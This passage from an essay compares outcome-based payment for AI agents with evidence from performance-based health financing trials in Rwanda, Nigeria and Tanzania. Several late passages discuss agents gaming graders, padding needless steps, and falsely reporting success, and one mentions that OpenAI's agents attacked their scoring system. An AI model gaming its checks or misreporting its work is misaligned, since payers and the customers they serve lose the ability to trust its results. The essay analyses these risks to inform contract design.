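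When the payment does not measure quality, it helps if the provider bears the later costs of its own work. Holmström and Milgrom compare fast-food restaurants run by franchisees, who kept at least 90% of sales, with almost identical ones run by salaried managers, who typically had no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant lowers the value of its own business, so a strong reward for sales is less dangerous. A programming agent usually works on the payer's code, so its provider is in the same position as the salaried manager. A contract that pays for each fix but also makes the provider maintain the code for two years at a fixed price would bring the provider closer to the franchisee's position. The provider would then pay to fix problems caused by its own shortcuts, at least until the two years were nearly over.

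## Paying by outcome compared with other ways of paying

Defining, checking and enforcing an outcome costs money, so outcome payment is worthwhile only if it achieves more than a simpler arrangement would. The best evidence comes from health schemes, because a few of them compared paying for results with providing the same support regardless of results.

### What else a results scheme brings

Many evaluations compare clinics in a results-based scheme with clinics that carry on as before. This comparison can't show whether paying for results works, because the scheme changes several things at once. In many low-income countries, the health ministry hires the staff and buys the drugs, and a local clinic has no budget of its own. Under a results-based scheme called performance-based financing, the clinic gets money, the freedom to decide how to spend it, more visits from supervisors and a committee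 of local residents that helps to run it. If more women then give birth there, the reason may be that the clinic is paid for each birth, or that it could now buy delivery equipment.

A fairer comparison is between clinics paid by outcome and clinics that get the same money and support regardless of their results. The World Bank calls this unconditional funding direct facility financing. Nobody has to verify a count of results before paying it.

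De Walque and colleagues pooled data from projects in Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe that tested both performance-based financing and unconditional funding. They compared ten measures of care for mothers and children, such as prenatal visits, measles vaccination and contraception. Both arrangements often improved on business as usual. Performance-based financing did clearly better than unconditional funding only at getting women to give birth in a health facility, even though some of the unconditionally funded clinics received much less money.

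How much each project shows about the condition depends on how much money the comparison clinics received. The table gives results from two of the five countries and from a later evaluation in Tanzania.

| Country | Funding of comparison facilities, relative to those in the scheme | Births in a facility | Four or more prenatal visits | Childhood vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Equal | +8.1 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |
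| Nigeria | Half | +10.1 points | No clear effect | −6.0 points (weak evidence) |
| Tanzania | About a third | No clear effect | +7.7 points | +8.7 points (measles) |

### Equal money in Rwanda

The Rwandan trial best isolates the effect of making pay depend on results. Basinga, Gertler and colleagues (2011), in *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda*, followed 166 facilities for 23 months. Eighty earned fees for 14 services, reduced if their quality score fell short. The other 86 received a budget increase equal to the average the first group earned. Both groups spent about three quarters of the extra money on staff pay, so staff got a similar raise whether or not it depended on results.

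The share of births in a facility rose by 8.1 percentage points more under the fees, an increase of 23% over the starting level. Check-ups for young children also rose, and prenatal consultations followed the clinical guidelines somewhat more closely. The fees had no clear effect on the share of women who made four prenatal visits or the share of children who were fully immunised.

Basinga and colleagues found the largest effects where the fee was high and the work was easy. A birth earned the facility $4.59, while a woman's fourth prenatal visit earned $0.37 and required staff to reach her early in pregnancy. A child's check-up earned only $0.18, but referring a malnourished child to hospital earned another $1.83. Almost half of Rwandan children were stunted, so staff had a good reason to bring children in for check-ups.

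The randomisation was imperfect because the government redrew district boundaries just before the trial, and the researchers had to switch the assignment of eight districts. The two groups still looked similar at the start, except that more women in the fee-earning group already made four prenatal visits.

The trial also had no group that received nothing extra. Ngo and Bauhoff (2018), in *The Medium-Run and Scale-Up Effects of Performance-Based Financing*, therefore used household surveys to compare both Rwandan groups with nine other African countries. Both groups improved relative to those countries on births in a facility and on four prenatal visits. They gained about the same amount on prenatal visits, so the fees had seemed useless in the original trial because the unconditional money worked just as well. The fees increased facility births more than the unconditional money did, and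 their effect grew over 52 months. Rwanda was carrying out other reforms at the time, including a large expansion of health insurance. Ngo and Bauhoff adjusted for insurance but could not fully separate the effects of the other reforms.

### Half the money in Nigeria

*Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) reports a three-year trial in Nigeria, in 52 randomly assigned districts with more than nine million people. Facilities in both groups got operating grants, control over their spending and the same supervision. Those in the performance group also earned an amount equal to their grants in payments tied to the quantity and quality of their services. The group without performance payments therefore had less money, which makes its results more striking.

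The performance group gained 10.1 points more than the unconditional group on births. The unconditional group did about six points better on vaccination and mosquito net use, though the evidence for those differences is weak. Most measures of quality improved in both groups compared with similar districts in neighbouring states, and the two groups differed little.

Since the performance group had twice the money, the trial can't show whether the fees or the extra funding increased births. It provides clearer evidence about the other services, because the fees and the funding together failed to improve them. Khanna and colleagues note that the unconditionally funded facilities may have worked harder in the hope of earning bonuses later, which would make the fees look less effective than they were.

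A rough calculation shows why the choice of indicators matters. The performance scheme cost about $1.75 more per person each year. If there are 40 births a year per 1,000 people, the 10.1 points amount to about four extra births in a facility, at roughly $430 each. The scheme paid for some 20 services, and most of those fees bought no measurable gain over unconditional funding. If it had paid only for births in a facility, at de Walque and colleagues' illustrative fee of $12, and about two thirds of births took place in one, the fees would have come to about $315 per 1,000 people. That is less than $80 for each extra birth, if the effect stayed the same. Even then, most of the money would have gone to births that would have taken place there anyway. Khanna and colleagues similarly suggest funding all facilities directly and paying for results only on selected services.

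### Newer evidence from Tanzania

The most recent large evaluation is more favourable to results-based financing. *Does dosage matter?* (Loha, Somville and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Tanzanian districts that had such a scheme with six that did not, between 2016 and 2020. All facilities in both groups also received direct government funding. The scheme improved 36 of 71 measures, including early prenatal visits, the supply of drugs, waiting times and how kindly staff treated women in labour.

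The districts were not randomly assigned, and a more cautious statistical test leaves 26 clear improvements instead of 36. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the payment condition from the effect of extra money, because facilities in the scheme received about three times as much as the others. Half of the government's direct funding already depended on performance, so even the comparison facilities had some incentive.

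When Loha and colleagues asked facility managers to divide coins among the features of the scheme by importance, the managers gave 87% more coins to extra funds for the facility than to incentives for staff. Half of the health workers in the scheme thought that service quality would be as good or better if all the money went to the facility and none to them, even though they had an interest in saying the opposite.

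Births in a facility did not increase more under the scheme than in the other districts, although they earned the highest fee, $12.50. The scheme also paid community health workers for each woman they escorted to a facility to give birth. The number of women escorted per worker in a three-month period rose from 2.5 to 11.4 under the scheme and from 3.3 to 7.3 in the other districts. The workers had apparently escorted women who would have gone anyway, so a payer who counted escorts would have greatly overestimated the scheme's effect.

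*The effect of performance based financing interventions on health worker motivation* (2025) found little sign in six national pilots that bonuses made health workers care less about the work itself, which is another worry critics have had about these schemes. Compared with business as usual, motivation rose in Nigeria and the Kyrgyz Republic and did not clearly change in the other four countries.

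### What the reviews conclude

According to Loha and colleagues, a 2021 review by Diaconu and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found a similar pattern across countries. Results-based schemes improved some of the services they paid for and some they didn't pay for, and did little harm to services of either kind.

A program can also pay the patient. *Financial Incentives to Increase Utilization of Reproductive Maternal and Child Health Services* (2021) combined studies of performance-based financing, vouchers and cash transfers to families. De Walque and colleagues report that average gains ranged from two to seven percentage points and were similar for all three, except that cash transfers increased prenatal visits more. There was also weak evidence that the gains came from the extra income rather than the incentive. Paying the person served makes most sense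 when the result depends on what that person does. If refunds keep failing because shoppers don't send a photograph of the damage, a store could offer them a small credit for sending one instead of paying its agent more per refund.

Dijkstra, whose review also covers education, energy and water, calls the evidence mixed and contradictory. Payment by results has worked in some cases, but the few studies that examined its cost-effectiveness disagree. Dijkstra considers it most suitable when few steps separate the work from the result, the result is tangible and the recipient is a commercial firm, such as one bringing electricity to poor households. If the payer and recipient already want the same thing, the recipient mostly needs resources, and defining and measuring indicators is a needless expense.

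However, the evidence on commercial firms is limited because programmes that pay them rarely have a good comparison group. Dijkstra notes that it is often unknown whether these programmes had side effects or whether another approach would have been cheaper.

### The case for performance pay as one tool among several

Critics have called performance-based financing a donor-driven fad that imposed one model on very different countries. According to de Walque and Kandpal's *Reviewing the evidence on health financing for effective coverage* (2022), defenders reply that the schemes moved whole health systems away from funding inputs and towards openness about results, and that local officials adapted the basic design to their own needs. If so, a trial that compares individual clinics would miss part of the benefit. But dashboards and published accounts can also make results visible without a fee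 for each service.

De Walque and Kandpal take a middle position. They told LSE in an interview that the question should be how and in what sequence to use performance pay, rather than whether to use it. In an article republished by the Center for Global Development, they recommend starting with 18 to 24 months of direct funding and support for patients. They say the government should then find out what still limits care, and pay for performance only on services with large remaining gaps. They also advise checking that health workers control the result.

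A store could follow the same sequence with an agent, only faster. Suppose it pays a fixed fee for two months and finds that the agent fails on 40 of every 100 refund requests. In 25 of the 40, the order record is missing or wrong, which only the store can fix. A success fee would not prevent those 25 failures, but it would raise the provider's price. Once the store has repaired its records, it can add a success fee to reduce the remaining failures, and it will know how well the agent did without one.

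### Four ways to pay for an agent

The three main alternatives to paying by outcome are paying for use and monitoring the work, paying a fixed fee and keeping the right to leave, and paying a base fee plus a bonus for each success.

| Contract | Who bears the risk | What is tempting to fake | What the payer has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome payment | The provider pays for failed attempts | Success | Claimed successes, all of them or a random sample backed by a fine |
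| Payment per use, with monitoring | The payer pays for failed attempts | The amount of work, for example through needless steps | The usage count, and whether the steps were necessary |
| Fixed fee, with the right to leave | The payer bears poor results until it leaves; the provider bears extra volume | Good quality during trials and before renewal | A sample of results, often enough to notice a decline |
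| Base fee plus success bonus | Both | Success, for a smaller reward | Claimed successes, but fewer of them |

In this invented example, a store receives 1,000 refund requests a month, and each one costs the provider $0.50 to handle. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the store pays $600 a month under each of the four contracts. The provider's profit is in brackets.

| Contract | 60% success | 40% success | 80% success | Twice the requests, 60% success |
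|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per success | $600 ($100) | $400 (−$100) | $800 ($300) | $1,200 ($200) |
| $0.60 per request | $600 ($100) | $600 ($100) | $600 ($100) | $1,200 ($200) |
| $600 a month | $600 ($100) | $600 ($100) | $600 ($100) | $600 (−$400) |
| $300 a month plus $0.50 per success | $600 ($100) | $500 ($0) | $700 ($200) | $900 (−$100) |

Under payment per use, the provider gains nothing from claiming a false success, so the payer doesn't need to verify that each job succeeded, but does need to watch for waste. If the provider charges for each step instead of each request, it earns more when its agent looks up the same order three times. Monitoring can reveal this, but somebody has to judge which steps were necessary, which may take as much expertise as judging the result.

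A fixed fee removes the reward for false successes and needless steps, but it tempts the provider to cut costs. Suppose the provider in the example switches to a cheaper model that saves it $200 a month, raising its monthly profit from $100 to $300. If it would otherwise have kept the contract for two years and earned $2,400, the switch earns it more only if the store takes more than eight months to notice and leave. The store's right to leave is therefore a better deterrent if the store checks a sample of results every month. A mistaken verdict does little harm under a fixed fee, because it affects the store's general impression of the agent but not a payment.

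Switching providers also has to be cheap. If switching costs the store $3,000 and the decline in quality costs it $100 a month, the store loses less by staying for the remaining two years. A provider that knows this can let quality slip by about that much. The store can limit the damage by keeping its own copies of instructions, records and test cases, so that a new agent can take over quickly.

Combining base pay with a smaller bonus for success reduces the gain from each false claim, so the payer can deter false claims with less checking. In the earlier example with a $90 fine and a $10 price, the payer had to check 10% of claims. At a 60% success rate, a base of $3 per task and a bonus of $5 would give the provider the same average income, and the payer would have to check only about 5%. But the payer would lose the $3 base on every failed task.

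If the base is a monthly sum, a provider can collect it without doing any work. In the store example, a provider that ignored every request would still collect $300 and save its $500 in costs, making three times its usual profit that month. The contract therefore also needs to give the buyer the right to leave, or set a minimum standard for earning the base.

### Why Salesforce changed its unit

When customers pay per use, the bill depends on what counts as a use. Salesforce's move from $2 per conversation to about $0.10 per action makes sense because a conversation is a poor measure of an agent's work. At $2, a customer paid the same for a conversation about opening hours as for one in which the agent changed an order, issued a refund and updated three records. An agent that tidies a sales database overnight has no conversation to charge for.

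At $0.10 per action, a conversation with three actions costs $0.30, and it takes 20 actions to reach the old flat price of $2. Customers with simple requests save money, and Salesforce can charge for background work. But customers now pay more when the agent takes a roundabout route, whereas Salesforce bore that extra cost under the flat price per conversation. The bill is also harder to predict, because customers have to forecast the number of actions as well as the number of shoppers.

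Neither price depends on success, so the change did not bring Salesforce closer to outcome payment. It did tie the price more closely to the effort involved. Actions are also easy to count in very different kinds of work, whereas a customer support resolution has no obvious equivalent in a sales database. Since buying Fin, Salesforce has charged by both actions and resolutions.

### Which lessons carry over from clinics

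The strongest finding from the clinics, that unconditional money often does as much as payment for results, probably applies least to AI agents. The clinics were very short of cash. In Nigeria, the two schemes supplied about 95% of the money that facilities could spend on running costs. A clinic that has run out of drugs can improve care just by buying more. A well-funded software company already has the computing it needs, and an unconditional grant from a customer would give it little reason to improve its agent.

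With AI agents too, the effect of outcome payment is hard to separate from the effects of changes made alongside it. A store that adopts outcome payment usually has to write down its refund policy, connect the agent to its order system and start reading conversations. Each of these changes can raise the success rate under any form of payment. A seller that compares results before and after the new contract will attribute the whole improvement to the payment method.

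The clinic trials also don't show what happens when all of the pay depends on success. The fees came on top of ordinary budgets and salaries, so the trials tested something closer to a base fee plus a bonus. In Nigeria, the bonuses added only 10% to 20% to health workers' salaries. The trials' modest effects may therefore understate how much paying only for success would increase both effort and gaming.

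Agents also respond to incentives more thoroughly than nurses do. Health workers in Tanzania could name only about half of the 14 services that earned a fee, and they could not pursue fees they didn't remember. Training an agent on scores, by contrast, reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Short tasks and commercial providers favour outcome payment by Dijkstra's criteria, but agents' skill at exploiting tests counts against it, particularly where the verifier sees only what the agent produces. Refunds suit outcome payment on both counts. A six-month engineering project is a poor fit because its value emerges slowly and the agent has many chances to pass the test without delivering that value.

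Changing the contract would remove only part of that danger. OpenAI's agents attacked their scoring system when no money depended on it, and a model trained to pass tests may still do this under a fixed fee. A false report of success would then not directly earn the provider any extra money, but the payer could still act on it, for example by telling a shopper that a refund is on its way.

Nobody appears to have published a trial like Nigeria's for AI agents. A large payer could run one by hiring several providers, randomly assigning each to outcome payment or a fixed fee, and giving them all the same data and supervision. It would compare the two groups on a result that neither contract pays for, such as how many shoppers come back with the same problem. The effect might be small even if outcome payment works, because most providers sell the same agent to many customers. A provider that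 gets 1% of its revenue from a store has little reason to retrain its agent to suit that store's contract, whereas a clinic may get nearly all its spending money from one scheme.
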